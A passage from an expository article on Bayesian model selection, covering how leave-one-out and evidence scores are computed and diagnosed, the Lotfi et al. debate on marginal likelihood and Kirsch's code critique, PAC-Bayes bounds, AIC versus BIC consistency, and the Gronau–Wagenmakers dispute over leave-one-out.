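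Averaging over splits can also be unstable. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and tails ten times, and half the tosses are used for training. In one of the worst splits, the model trains on ten tails and must predict ten heads. The uniform-prior model's log score on this split is −12.8, against −6.9 for a fair coin. This barely affects the average, since only 2 of the 184,756 splits are so lopsided. But a predictor that used the observed frequency of heads would give heads zero probability, and one such split would make its average minus infinity. Fong and Holmes suggest a median or trimmed mean as a more stable alternative.

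An analyst can limit her freedom by deciding, before she sees any scores, how much data to set aside, or by reporting the comparison at several amounts. Fong and Holmes also suggest reporting the terms that the cumulative score omits. These terms sum to the average log evidence of the training sets, which can serve as a separate score for the prior.

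## Computing and testing the two scores in practice

The coin and the normal mean have exact formulas for every prediction and for the evidence. Most Bayesian models have neither, so analysts work from samples of the posterior. They usually draw these with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A typical run returns 4,000 draws. Scores computed from these draws have errors that can exceed the difference between two candidates' scores.

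### Leave-one-out from a single fit

The direct way to compute leave-one-out is to refit the model without observation $i$, average $p(y_i\mid\theta)$ over the new draws, and take the logarithm. That takes one MCMC run per observation.

Importance sampling avoids the refits by reusing draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ from the posterior for all the data. That posterior is proportional to the leave-one-out posterior times $p(y_i\mid\theta)$. Weighting each draw by $1/p(y_i\mid\theta_s)$ therefore removes the influence of observation $i$, and the estimate is

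$$\hat p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\left(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta_s)}\right)^{-1}.$$

This is the sampled version of Watanabe's formula for leave-one-out cross-validation, but a few draws under which $y_i$ is very improbable can dominate the sum.

Even the four coin tosses show the problem. After three heads and a tail, the posterior is $20\,\theta^3(1-\theta)$, and predicting the tail from the heads gives each posterior draw the weight $1/(1-\theta)$. The average weight is 5, and its reciprocal, 1/5, is the correct probability of the tail. But the variance of the weights is infinite, because draws close to $\theta=1$ are rare and have very large weights. If a head is left out instead, the weight is $1/\theta$, and its variance is 5/9.

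Pareto smoothing reduces this instability. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (the top 190 of 4,000) and replaces them with smoothed values. The fitted shape parameter, Pareto-$k$, measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have infinite variance when $k\ge0.5$ and an infinite mean when $k\ge1$. With more than about 2,000 draws, the usual rule is to trust the estimate if $k\le0.7$ and otherwise refit the model without that observation. For the coin, the theoretical value of $k$ is 1/2 for the toss that landed tails and 1/4 for each toss that landed heads, so a single model fit is enough.

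### When refitting is wrong

In November 2026 Aki Vehtari and Florence Bockting tested these methods in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*. They ran each method up to 100 times, with new random seeds, on each of 37 combinations of model and dataset. In about half of the combinations, they held out whole groups of observations. They picked hard cases on purpose, so the failure rates do not represent everyday use.

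Importance sampling was accurate when every $k$ was at most 0.7. When any $k$ exceeded 0.7, it usually overestimated the score, in one case by 249 log units, and quadrupling the number of draws seldom helped. The $k$ rule is needed even though the method estimates its own total error. In six cases that estimate was below one log unit when the real error was between 1.1 and 3.4, and only the $k$ rule flagged the problem. The rule also rejects some accurate runs. On one model, it rejected 89% of the runs although the typical error was only 0.33.

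Researchers usually treat refitting as exact and use it to judge the faster methods. To get a better reference, Vehtari and Bockting combined the draws from each refit with the draws from the full posterior. They tested 24 original combinations and 13 versions of the same models with some parameters integrated out. Among the original 24, refitting was accurate to within one log unit of this reference in 18 and failed badly in five, always by giving too low a score.

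This happens because the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, too low. Suppose the true prediction is 0.2 and the sampled average is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance. The mean of the two logarithms is −1.75, while $\ln 0.2$ is −1.61. In general the shortfall is about half the squared relative error of the average. Importance sampling averages $1/p$ and then takes minus the logarithm, so its estimate tends to be too high instead. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that at least one is inaccurate.

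Three situations made the bias of refitting large:

- **The model was too narrow for the data.** A Poisson model of cockroach counts made some observations so improbable that only a few draws gave them any real chance. The score was 17 log units too low. On another dataset it was 78 too low, and still 69 too low with four times as many draws.
- **Many small errors added up.** With 316 held-out groups, the total was 5 log units too low, although the average error per group was under 0.02.
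- **One group had a strong influence.** For a dataset of 20 people with up to 120 observations each, refitting draws the left-out person's own parameters from the general population. Few such draws fit 120 observations at once, and the score was about 48 log units too low.

The diagnostic Vehtari and Bockting propose for refitting rejected every run in all five cases where refitting failed, but it also rejected nearly every run on two models where refitting was accurate.

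They recommend starting with importance sampling from one fit and moving to methods that need more computation only when a check fails. The next main step is a single extra MCMC run that samples from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors. The basic version of this method had a typical error below one log unit in 18 of 35 combinations, compared with 14 for ordinary importance sampling. Refitting comes last, together with the reference method, which uses the same draws.

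Computing a score precisely is sometimes unnecessary. When the cockroach model used a negative binomial distribution, which allows more spread than a Poisson, every method came within about one log unit of the reference. An analyst who already knows that the Poisson model fits badly has little reason to compute its score precisely. An error of two log units also matters little if the candidates differ by 20. The study measured only the computational error in one model's score, not the error in the difference between two models or the uncertainty from limited data.

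### Approximating the evidence

The evidence is harder to compute than the leave-one-out score. MCMC doesn't compute the evidence, because it compares parameter values by the ratio of their posterior probabilities, and the evidence cancels out of that ratio. In principle we could estimate it by drawing parameters from the prior and averaging the probability they give to the data. For a neural network this fails in practice, because random draws from the prior will almost never include a good set of weights.

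The Laplace approximation replaces the integral with the area under a bell curve. It finds the peak $\hat w$ of the posterior, measures how sharply the peak curves, and computes

$$\log p(D)\approx\log p(D\mid\hat w)+\log p(\hat w)+\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac12\log\det\Sigma,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the fitted bell curve. For the coin, the peak is at 3/4, the height is 0.105 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.217. The approximation gives 0.057, against a true evidence of 0.050.

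The Laplace approximation does much worse when the posterior has many peaks. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts readings with mean $\sin w$, where the prior spreads $w$ evenly between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Because the sine repeats, widening the range adds good and bad solutions at the same rate, and the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation accounts for only one peak, so its estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

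Neural networks have many peaks for at least two reasons. First, relabelling the hidden units of a layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so ten units already give $10!$, or 3.6 million, equivalent peaks. Counting only one of them understates the log evidence by about 15, though this could be corrected by counting the relabellings. Second, networks also have good solutions that make different predictions, and nobody knows how many. The covariance matrix can also be too large to use in full. For a network with 11 million weights it has more than $10^{14}$ entries, so practical versions keep only its diagonal or some blocks.

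Variational methods instead maximize a lower bound on the log evidence, usually called the ELBO. They choose a simple distribution $q$ to stand in for the posterior, and the bound is

$$\log p(D)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gap between the two sides equals the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior. If $q$ suits one candidate better than another, the ranking can change even though both bounds are valid. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (2026) studies this in Bayesian linear regression, where exact answers are available, and reports that tuning by the bound does not always have the Occam's razor effect of the evidence.

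The leave-one-out diagnostics can also miss errors caused by an approximate integral. For the dataset with 316 groups, Vehtari and Bockting integrated out each group's parameters with a plain Laplace approximation and then used importance sampling. The score was 22 log units too low, yet no $k$ exceeded 0.44 and every run passed the checks. Comparing draws could not reveal the error because it was the same in every draw.

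### Does higher evidence mean better predictions?

The candidate with the highest evidence may not predict best after training, even if the evidence is computed exactly. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence evaluates the prior, while a user who wants predictions needs a good posterior.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence is the right tool for comparing fixed hypotheses. General relativity made a narrow prediction about Mercury's orbit, while rival theories could have accommodated many orbits, so the observed orbit supports relativity. This comparison does not call for fitting relativity to the orbit first. Unlike many critics of the evidence, Lotfi and colleagues therefore do not consider its sensitivity to the prior a defect.

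Their simplest test is the normal-mean problem from the previous section. They widened the prior, and also built a model with a narrow prior centred in the wrong place. This model fits the data worse than one with a vague prior, but its evidence is higher.

A test with Fourier series shows how long the evidence can favor the wrong model. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves up to order 9, with a little noise. They drew the curve's coefficients of order $d$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/d^2$. They compared a model with waves up to order 9, which could reproduce the true curve, with one that stopped at order 3. Both models had a standard normal prior on every coefficient.

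The order-3 model had a log evidence of 53.8, against 28.9 for the order-9 model, although the order-9 model fitted the true curve much better. The order-9 model predicted the next point better after about 50 observations, but its early predictions had been so poor that its log evidence did not catch up until $n=297$. From about 50 to 296 observations, the evidence therefore selected the worse predictor.

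The prior caused the delay, because the true order-9 coefficients have a standard deviation of 1/81 and the standard normal prior was therefore 81 times too wide. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior with the right widths, its predictions hardly changed, but its evidence rose to about the level of the order-3 model. The low evidence correctly reflected the poor original prior, but an analyst with 100 observations who used it to pick a predictor would have picked the wrong one.

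The experiment uses a single simulated curve and a deliberately poor prior, so it shows that a long reversal can happen but not how often. The conditional evidence, computed after training on about the first 85 points, favoured the order-9 model.

### Gaussian processes and deep kernels

Evidence has its best practical record in Gaussian processes. These models treat the values of an unknown function as jointly normal, and a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The kernel has tuning constants such as the length-scale, the distance over which the function's values stay related. With the covariance matrix $K$ of the $n$ observations, the evidence is exact:

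$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\,y^\top K^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det K-\tfrac n2\log2\pi.$$

The first term measures fit. The second penalizes flexibility, since a very short length-scale makes the observations nearly independent and the determinant large. An analyst can follow the gradient of this formula for many constants at once, using only the training data. Cross-validating ten constants with five values each would mean testing 9.8 million settings. (The contrast is less stark for leave-one-out, because $K^{-1}$ also gives all the leave-one-out predictions, and their score has gradients too.)

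Lotfi and colleagues say that tuning Gaussian processes by the evidence works much better than standard cross-validation, but they cite earlier work for this and do not run the comparison themselves. They also mention Bayesian principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of directions that explain most of the variation in a dataset. Maximum likelihood always chooses the largest number of directions available, while the evidence identifies the true number as data accumulate.

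On data simulated with a length-scale of 4, maximizing the evidence overestimated the length-scale, especially with fewer than 20 observations, so the fitted curves were too smooth. The bias disappeared with more data. Maximizing the conditional evidence gave the same bias, because it also selects a single best value and ignores the uncertainty about it.

Tuning many constants can also cause overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process and set the network's weights by maximizing the evidence on 50 points. The mean then followed the training data closely, but the predictions beyond those data were confident and wrong. In effect, the procedure had fitted the prior to this one dataset. Conditional evidence does not prevent this, because it also increases with fit to a fixed set of points.

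Deep kernel learning lies between these two cases. A neural network transforms the inputs before they enter the kernel, and maximizing the evidence sets all its weights. Lotfi and colleagues compared this with maximizing the conditional evidence, which is computed by training on 90% of the data and scoring the rest. On regression datasets, maximizing the conditional evidence gave better predictions when training data were scarce, and the gap closed as the data grew. It also did better when they trained on one task and tested on a related one, such as training on handwritten characters from many alphabets and testing on handwritten letters and digits, or estimating head poses for people not seen in training.

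The researchers consider these results the most useful in practice. A follow-up, *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), maintains this position. It acknowledges that evidence can be misaligned with generalization, recommends conditional evidence to counter underfitting, and suggests averaging over the tuning constants where computation allows.

### Training speed as a substitute

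The log evidence is a sum of sequential prediction scores, so a model that learns quickly tends to have a smaller total loss. Clare Lyle and co-authors used this in 2020 to build an estimator that takes little compute. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes a family of evidence estimators that need only the losses sampled while gradient descent trains a model, and similar performance estimators for neural networks. During the first pass through the data, the loss on each batch is a score on examples the network has not yet learned from, so adding up these losses gives something like a sequential score, with a single set of weights in place of the posterior.

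Lotfi and colleagues dispute the 2020 paper's claim that models that train faster have higher evidence. Their counterexample again involves estimating a normal mean. The model with the vague prior needs fewer observations to reach an accurate posterior than the model with the narrow, misplaced prior, but its evidence is lower because its first prediction is so bad. The claim holds only if the models start from similar predictions. They also trained six image classifiers on between 250 and 45,000 images and found that some of the faster learners ended up less accurate.

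The objection applies to the word "faster" more than to the sum of losses. The area under a learning curve depends on both its starting height and how steeply it falls, whereas counting only the observations needed for a good posterior ignores the starting height. A refinement by Ru and colleagues (2021) gives more weight to the last passes through the data. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a review by Andreas Kirsch in ICLR Blogposts, reports that this version ranked network designs better than early stopping or learning-curve extrapolation did. Conditional evidence likewise discounts the early terms.

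### Image networks and the dispute over the code

Lotfi and colleagues also tested 25 convolutional and residual image-recognition networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets. They estimated each network's evidence with the Laplace approximation and compared the ranking with test accuracy. The correlation depended on the prior precision, a constant that sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero. It was positive at a precision of 100, negative at 0.1 and more negative at 0.001, although the precision had little effect on accuracy.

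Tuning a separate precision for each layer restored a positive correlation. With a single tuned precision for the whole network, the correlation stayed negative among the convolutional networks. Lotfi and colleagues see no principle for deciding how many precisions to tune. But the experiment cannot show whether the fault lies in the evidence or in the Laplace approximation, which penalizes large networks and wide priors even when the exact evidence would not.

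They again used conditional evidence as the remedy. They trained each network on 80% of the training data, used 5% to rescale the approximate posterior, and scored the remaining 15% with 20 draws. Conditional evidence correlated positively with accuracy at every precision.

Kirsch read the code behind the first version of the paper and found that, for the neural networks, it had computed something else. With held-out cases $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and posterior draws $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the two quantities are

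$$\underbrace{\log\frac1K\sum_{k}\prod_{j}p(y_j\mid w_k)}_{\text{conditional evidence}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_{j}\log\frac1K\sum_{k}p(y_j\mid w_k)}_{\text{validation score}}.$$

Suppose there are two draws and two held-out cases. One draw gives each outcome a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. The conditional evidence is $\ln 0.41\approx-0.89$, and the validation score is $\ln0.25\approx-1.39$. Conditional evidence is higher because it uses the first case to give more weight to the better draw, which improves the prediction of the second. The code had computed the validation score averaged over the cases, which is ordinary cross-validation with one split.

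Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged the bug, corrected it in a second version and replied in 2022. They said that the bug affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected results were qualitatively the same, and that it had not affected the density, Fourier, Gaussian process or deep kernel experiments, almost all of which use exact values. They also said they had not proposed conditional evidence as a replacement for cross-validation. Their conclusions about the ordinary evidence did not depend on it.

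Kirsch agreed that the bug was not a major problem for the paper's conclusions, though he said it affected more of the paper, namely the network experiments in two sections. The remaining disagreement was about whether conditional evidence is useful for networks in any way that a validation score is not. In their reply, Lotfi and colleagues said that conditional evidence correlated better with test accuracy than the validation loss did. Kirsch found that this validation loss came from a single set of weights per network. In his reading of the plots, the validation loss averaged over posterior draws, which was computed by accident for the first version of the paper, did better than conditional evidence. The current version says that the averaged loss achieves "a similar degree of correlation".

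Kirsch also overlaid the published plots and found that, for the convolutional networks, the corrected conditional evidence almost coincided with the single-network validation loss. This may be because the draws from the Laplace approximation were too similar for one held-out case to provide much information about the next. Using 100 draws instead of 20 made no difference, which fits that explanation. If it is right, the experiment provides little evidence about exact conditional evidence. However, Lotfi and colleagues repeated the test with a different sampler and got similar results, except for the largest networks, whose predictions were overconfident.

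Conditional evidence scores a model that keeps learning from the held-out cases as it goes through them. Most deployed predictors do not learn this way, so a validation score is closer to what their users care about. In Kirsch's test, a linear regression with 64 inputs and three candidate priors, evidence did not identify the best predictor. Conditional evidence, with half the data set aside for training, identified it only after 400 of the 500 observations had come in.

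### What PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee

A theoretical result seems to support choosing by evidence after all. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the expected loss on new data of a parameter value drawn at random from a posterior. They add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The log evidence has a similar structure:

$$\log p(D)=\mathbb E_{\text{posterior}}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

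For the coin, the two terms are −2.63 and 0.36, which give the log evidence of −3.00. Lotfi and colleagues report a theorem by Germain and co-authors (2016) that makes the link exact. If the log loss on one observation always lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected loss of a random posterior draw is at most

$$\frac{b}{1-e^{-b}}\Big[1-\big(p(D)\,\delta\big)^{1/n}\Big].$$

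The bound falls as the evidence rises, but it can be very loose. For example, if a model always gives both yes and no at least a 1% chance and has a log evidence of −300 on 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes (an average loss of 0.3 per outcome), the bound at $\delta=0.05$ is about 1.22. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

The guarantee also requires the analyst to fix the model before seeing the data. Comparing $M$ models means replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/M$, which raises the bound only slightly, to 1.26 for a million models in this example. But maximizing the evidence over a continuous constant compares infinitely many models, so this argument gives no guarantee. Lotfi and colleagues add that the bounds penalize wide priors much as the evidence does, so they share its tendency to underfit.

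They also object that the bound covers a single random draw, while Bayesians predict with the average over all draws, which can be much better. This objection does apply to the bound. They take the decomposition above as a sign that evidence, too, is about single draws, but that seems too strong, since by the chain rule the log evidence is also a sum of scores for averaged predictions.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, present more favourable results for a bound of this kind. Their version uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, which they approximate with a Gaussian process. They tested the bound for one residual network on two-class versions of three image collections. It ranked the collections correctly by difficulty, fell with the error as training data grew, and rose steadily as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. Several popular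 measures computed from trained weights failed such tests or reversed their trend when the learning rate changed.

These tests vary the data for a fixed network, so they do not show that the evidence picks the best network for a given dataset, which is the task in model selection. The Gaussian process also does not account for the training procedure or the features that a network learns, which can both affect accuracy. Zhang and Louis call computable approximations of such quantities for modern networks "a major open challenge".

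## Finding the true model versus predicting best

Suppose a computer simulates many rolls of a 100-sided die, and we compare two models of the results. The fair-die model gives every face a probability of 1/100. The flexible model puts a uniform prior on the unknown face probabilities. It has 99 free parameters because the probabilities must add up to one.

If the die is loaded, evidence and leave-one-out cross-validation agree. When half the faces have probability 1/200 and the other half 3/200, the flexible model gains about 0.13 log units over the fair-die model per roll. After 10,000 rolls, both scores favour it by more than 1,000 log units.

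If the die is fair, the scores behave very differently. The table shows the average lead of the fair-die model in log units.

| Rolls | Lead in log evidence | Lead in total leave-one-out log score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 187 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 301 | 49 |

The evidence against the flexible model keeps growing, while the leave-one-out lead levels off at 49.5, with a standard deviation of about 7. It does not fluctuate around zero, as one might expect if both models ended up making the same predictions.

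### The cost of an unnecessary parameter

The difference comes from how each score adds up the loss from estimating parameters. The growth rate of the evidence, described earlier, implies that a model with $d$ unnecessary parameters loses about $d/(2m)$ on each prediction it makes from $m$ observations. For a normal mean with known variance 1, this loss is half the squared error of the estimate, and that squared error averages $1/m$. Arlot and Celisse give the same figure per parameter for estimating a probability density by maximum likelihood.

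Leave-one-out makes $n$ predictions, each from $n-1$ observations. The evidence makes one prediction at each training size. Their total costs are

$$\underbrace{n\cdot\frac{d}{2(n-1)}\approx\frac d2}_{\text{leave-one-out}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_{m=1}^{n-1}\frac{d}{2m}\approx\frac d2\ln n+\text{constant}}_{\text{evidence}}.$$

The approximation fails for the first few predictions, which depend mostly on the prior, but those predictions affect only the constant. For the die, $d/2$ is 49.5, so ten times as many rolls add $49.5\times\ln 10\approx114$ to the lead in log evidence, raising it from 187 to 301.

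These are averages, and the larger model can score higher on a single dataset by chance. Against a mean fixed at zero, the free mean's leave-one-out lead was about $z^2/2-1$, where $z$ is the distance of the sample mean from zero in standard errors. If the true mean is zero, $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the lead averages −1/2. The free mean still scores higher whenever $z^2$ exceeds 2, which happens 16% of the time, whether there are a hundred readings or a million.

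With $d$ extra parameters, the larger model's lead tends to

$$\tfrac12\chi^2_d-d,$$

where $\chi^2_d$ is the sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. The first term is the improvement in fit that the extra parameters achieve by chance, and it averages $d/2$, so the lead averages $-d/2$. For the flexible die to win, $\chi^2_{99}$ would have to exceed 198, twice its average, and the chance of that is below one in ten million. Leave-one-out therefore almost always picks the fair die, even though its lead stops growing.

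Mistakes are much more common when a search can add parameters one at a time. Suppose ten irrelevant, uncorrelated variables are available for a regression, and leave-one-out is used to decide separately whether to include each one. Each has a 16% chance of being included, so the chance of including at least one is about 82%.

### AIC and BIC

Two widely used criteria make the same contrast without any held-out data. Both start from the maximised log-likelihood, the log probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, and subtract a penalty for the number of parameters $d$:

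$$\text{AIC: }\ \ln L_{\max}-d,\qquad\qquad\text{BIC: }\ \ln L_{\max}-\frac d2\ln n.$$

The usual definitions multiply these by −2, so that lower is better. In 1977 Stone showed that leave-one-out cross-validation is asymptotically equivalent to AIC, the Akaike information criterion. The expression $\tfrac12\chi^2_d-d$ is the difference in AIC between two nested models when the smaller is true.

BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, comes from Gideon Schwarz's 1978 approximation to the log evidence. In the Laplace approximation, the posterior covariance matrix shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so its determinant contributes $-\tfrac d2\ln n$. BIC keeps this term and drops the terms that don't grow with $n$, including the prior. For the hundred readings with $z=3$, BIC favors the free mean by $4.5-2.3=2.2$ log units, or odds of 9. The exact Bayes factor with a prior width of 1 is 8.6.

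BIC includes an unnecessary mean only when $z^2$ exceeds $\ln n$, which happens in 3.2% of samples of 100 readings, 0.24% of samples of 10,000 and 0.02% of samples of a million. This error rate tends to zero as $n$ grows, a property called selection consistency, while AIC's stays at 16%. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) prefers BIC as a one-step selection rule because it is consistent and clearly linked to Bayesian inference.

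However, Bayes factors aren't always consistent. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) proves that Bayes factors built on several proposed priors are inconsistent even when the smaller model is true. For a normal mean, this can happen if the prior narrows as fast as the standard error, because the Occam factor then stops shrinking. By the same theorem, all the Bayes factors examined are inconsistent for some true models when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample size.

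*Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) proves that leave-one-out picks the best candidate with probability tending to one if that candidate's long-run score is strictly higher than all the others'. The die and normal-mean examples don't meet this condition. A larger model that contains the truth eventually predicts as well as the smaller one, so their long-run scores tie and chance sometimes determines which one leave-one-out picks.

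### How much to hold out

Training on less of the data can make cross-validation consistent. Shao (1993), in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, proved that leave-one-out is inconsistent for choosing between linear models and that leaving out many observations makes it consistent. The held-out share has to tend to one while the number of training observations still grows without limit.

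A proof by Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, shows where this condition comes from. It compares a mean fixed at zero with a free mean, trains on $n_1$ of $n$ readings, and averages the squared errors over every possible split. In large samples, the algebra reduces to a simple rule. Cross-validation picks the free mean when

$$z^2>1+\frac{n}{n_1}.$$

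| Share of data used for training | Free mean wins if $z^2$ exceeds | Chance of this when the true mean is zero |
|---|---|---|
| All but one reading | 2 | 15.7% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 3 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 11 | 0.09% |

Training on a fixed share of the readings leaves a fixed chance of error, however large the sample. For that chance to fall to zero, $n/n_1$ must grow without limit, which is Shao's condition. The rule already averages over all possible splits, so more averaging would not help. Setting the threshold equal to BIC's $\ln n$ gives $n_1=n/(\ln n-1)$, or 28 training readings out of 100 and 169 out of 1,000.

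Estimating the free mean improves predictions only when the loss from estimation error, about $1/(2n)$ per prediction after training on $n$ readings, is less than the loss from wrongly assuming the mean is zero. The result of a test that trains on only 169 readings reflects the balance between these losses at $n = 169$, so the test can reject a parameter that would improve predictions at $n = 1{,}000$.

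### No rule does both

Suppose the true mean is 0.02 and there are 10,000 readings, so that $z$ averages 2. Predicting with zero loses an average of 0.0002 log units per future reading, while predicting with the sample mean loses 0.00005. BIC picks the sample mean only if $z^2$ exceeds 9.2, so it picks zero 85% of the time. AIC's threshold is 2, so it picks zero 28% of the time.

With more data, BIC would eventually choose correctly for this particular mean, but at every sample size it usually misses some smaller means. If a rule requires $z^2$ to exceed some threshold $c$, it will often miss a mean for which $z^2$ is just below $c$. That mistake adds about $c/(2n)$ to the loss per prediction, which is $c$ times the loss added by estimating the mean. A consistent rule needs a threshold that grows without limit, since otherwise it keeps admitting unnecessary parameters at a constant rate.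 Its worst-case loss relative to always estimating the mean therefore also grows without limit.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved a general result for regression that no selection procedure can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. A minimax-rate optimal procedure keeps its worst-case error within a constant factor of the lowest any method could achieve. AIC is minimax-rate optimal and BIC is consistent.

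The theorem compares worst cases at each sample size, so it does not rule out procedures that do well for any fixed truth as data accumulate. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) describes a data-driven index of whether a model with finitely many parameters fits the situation. Using the index to choose between AIC and BIC is asymptotically efficient whether or not such a model fits. Arlot and Celisse also mention work by Tim van Erven and co-authors on forecasts that can switch between models over time.

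Textbooks often oversimplify the choice by saying that BIC is good when the true model has finitely many parameters and AIC is good when it has infinitely many. Shao's *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (1997) partly supports this rule. It sorts selection procedures into one class that works when some fixed-size model is correct, another that works when none is, and a third of compromises between them. But in a study of simple linear regression, Yang found the rule "far from being accurate" as a guide to estimation. The rule fails, for instance, when the mean is 0.02, because the true model has one parameter but AIC still predicts better than BIC at 10,000 readings.

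BIC can also pick the worse predictor when the models are wrong, even as the sample size grows without bound. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which BIC selects the one with fewer parameters with probability tending to one, although the larger model better predicts an independent copy of the data.

### Comparing algorithms instead of models

Yang's 2007 paper shows that Shao's condition, which ordinary ten-fold cross-validation fails, does not apply to every comparison. In this broader setting, a selector is consistent if it picks the algorithm with the smaller error in the long run.

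The required split depends on how quickly the algorithms learn. Suppose the typical distance between the slower algorithm's predictions and the true curve is $r$ after training on $n_1$ observations. The total difference in squared error over $n_2$ held-out observations is then of order $n_2r^2$. Noise in the held-out outcomes shifts this total by an amount of order $\sqrt{n_2}\,r$, because noise matters only where the two predictors differ. The real difference dominates the noise if their ratio, $\sqrt{n_2}\,r$, grows without limit.

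- **Both algorithms learn at the parametric rate.** A correctly specified regression has $r\approx1/\sqrt{n_1}$, so $n_2/n_1$ must grow without limit. This is Shao's condition.
- **At least one learns more slowly.** A flexible curve-fitting method might have $r\approx n_1^{-1/4}$. Then $n_2$ need only grow faster than $\sqrt{n_1}$, and with 10,000 observations Yang's example of a suitable split would hold out about 920.

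Yang's theorem also requires that neither algorithm make extreme errors in small regions. When at least one algorithm learns slowly, he suggests splitting the data evenly between training and testing.

He tested this by simulating noisy points from three curves and fitting each dataset with a straight line, a quadratic and a smoothing spline, a flexible curve whose smoothness the data determine. He used samples of 100 to 1,600 points, with 200 repetitions each. When the true curve was a straight line, both the line and the quadratic were correct, and larger samples did not improve the choice at any fixed split. When the true curve was quadratic, the main competitor was the slower-converging spline, and larger samples did help. When the true curve had a narrow dip that only the spline could follow, repeated random splitting easily selected the right method, even with 90% of the data used for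 training.

Yang also compared two ways of combining splits. Averaging the errors over 100 random splits worked best overall, and a single split was clearly worse. Letting each split vote for an algorithm did poorly in the straight-line case when most of the data went to training, but it matched or beat averaging in the other two cases. He warns that choosing between two nearly equal algorithms can make predictions worse, and offers averaging their predictions as an alternative.

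Analysts usually don't know the learning rates in advance, so they can't choose a split from the theorem alone. But the theorem explains why a fixed 90/10 split can work well for choosing between a random forest and a linear regression, yet keep including useless variables when it is used to decide which ones belong in the regression.

### The dispute over leave-one-out

Psychologists who compare models of the mind want both to find the true model and to predict well, and in 2018 a debate about leave-one-out began in one of their journals. In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) asked how strongly leave-one-out would support a simple law if the data agreed with it perfectly. They required that the support be positive and grow with the data without limit.

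Their first law is that a coin always lands heads, and its rival is a model with an unknown probability of heads. With a uniform prior in the rival and $n$ heads in $n$ tosses, the law's leave-one-out lead is

$$-n\ln\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which tends to 1. After 100 heads, that gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, against the Bayes factor of 101 calculated earlier. Gronau and Wagenmakers convert the lead into a weight between 0 and 1, and the weight for the law never exceeds 0.731. For a prior of the form Beta$(a,b)$, a standard family of distributions for an unknown probability, the limit is $b$, so the prior continues to matter however many tosses there are. With $a=b=1/2$, the lead starts at 0.69 after one head and falls towards 0.5 as more heads come up. Evidence that agrees with the law then reduces the support for it.

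Their other two laws are that a coin is fair and that a normal mean is zero. For perfectly balanced data, the simple law's lead tends to 1 whatever the prior in the families they studied. The sample mean is exactly zero, so $z=0$ and the earlier formula $z^2/2-1$ gives the free mean a lead of −1. No dataset could favour the simple law more. With real data from a true simple law, its lead would average only 0.5, and it would lose 16% of the time.

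Gronau and Wagenmakers trace the problem to the shared training data, which help a model with free parameters but not a model with none. They also cite Anthony O'Hagan and Jonathan Forster's observation that AIC corresponds to a Bayes factor that first trains on one-fifth of the data. For a normal mean, if a fraction $f$ of the likelihood trains a flat prior, the Bayes factor favours the free mean when $z^2>\ln(1/f)/(1-f)$. This threshold equals AIC's threshold of 2 when $f$ is about 0.2.

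The reply by Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”*, accepts that leave-one-out is inconsistent but calls this unimportant. They make four main arguments:

- **The examples assume that a true model is on the list.** They recommend cross-validation for the M-open case, and consider real applications to be almost always of that kind. When no candidate is true, evidence will still settle on one of them with growing confidence.
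- **The two models become the same model.** After enough balanced tosses, the flexible model's posterior is concentrated near 1/2. It then makes little difference whether one reports that the coin is fair or that its probability of heads is about 1/2.
- **The larger model is safer for prediction.** It allows for the possibility that the law is slightly wrong, so it is less likely to understate uncertainty. They prefer it if it has a sensible prior and has passed checks against the data.
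- **Nobody should use these weights.** An analyst should consider the uncertainty in a leave-one-out difference, and, to combine models, should use stacking. Stacking chooses the weights that give the weighted average of the models' predictions the best leave-one-out log score.

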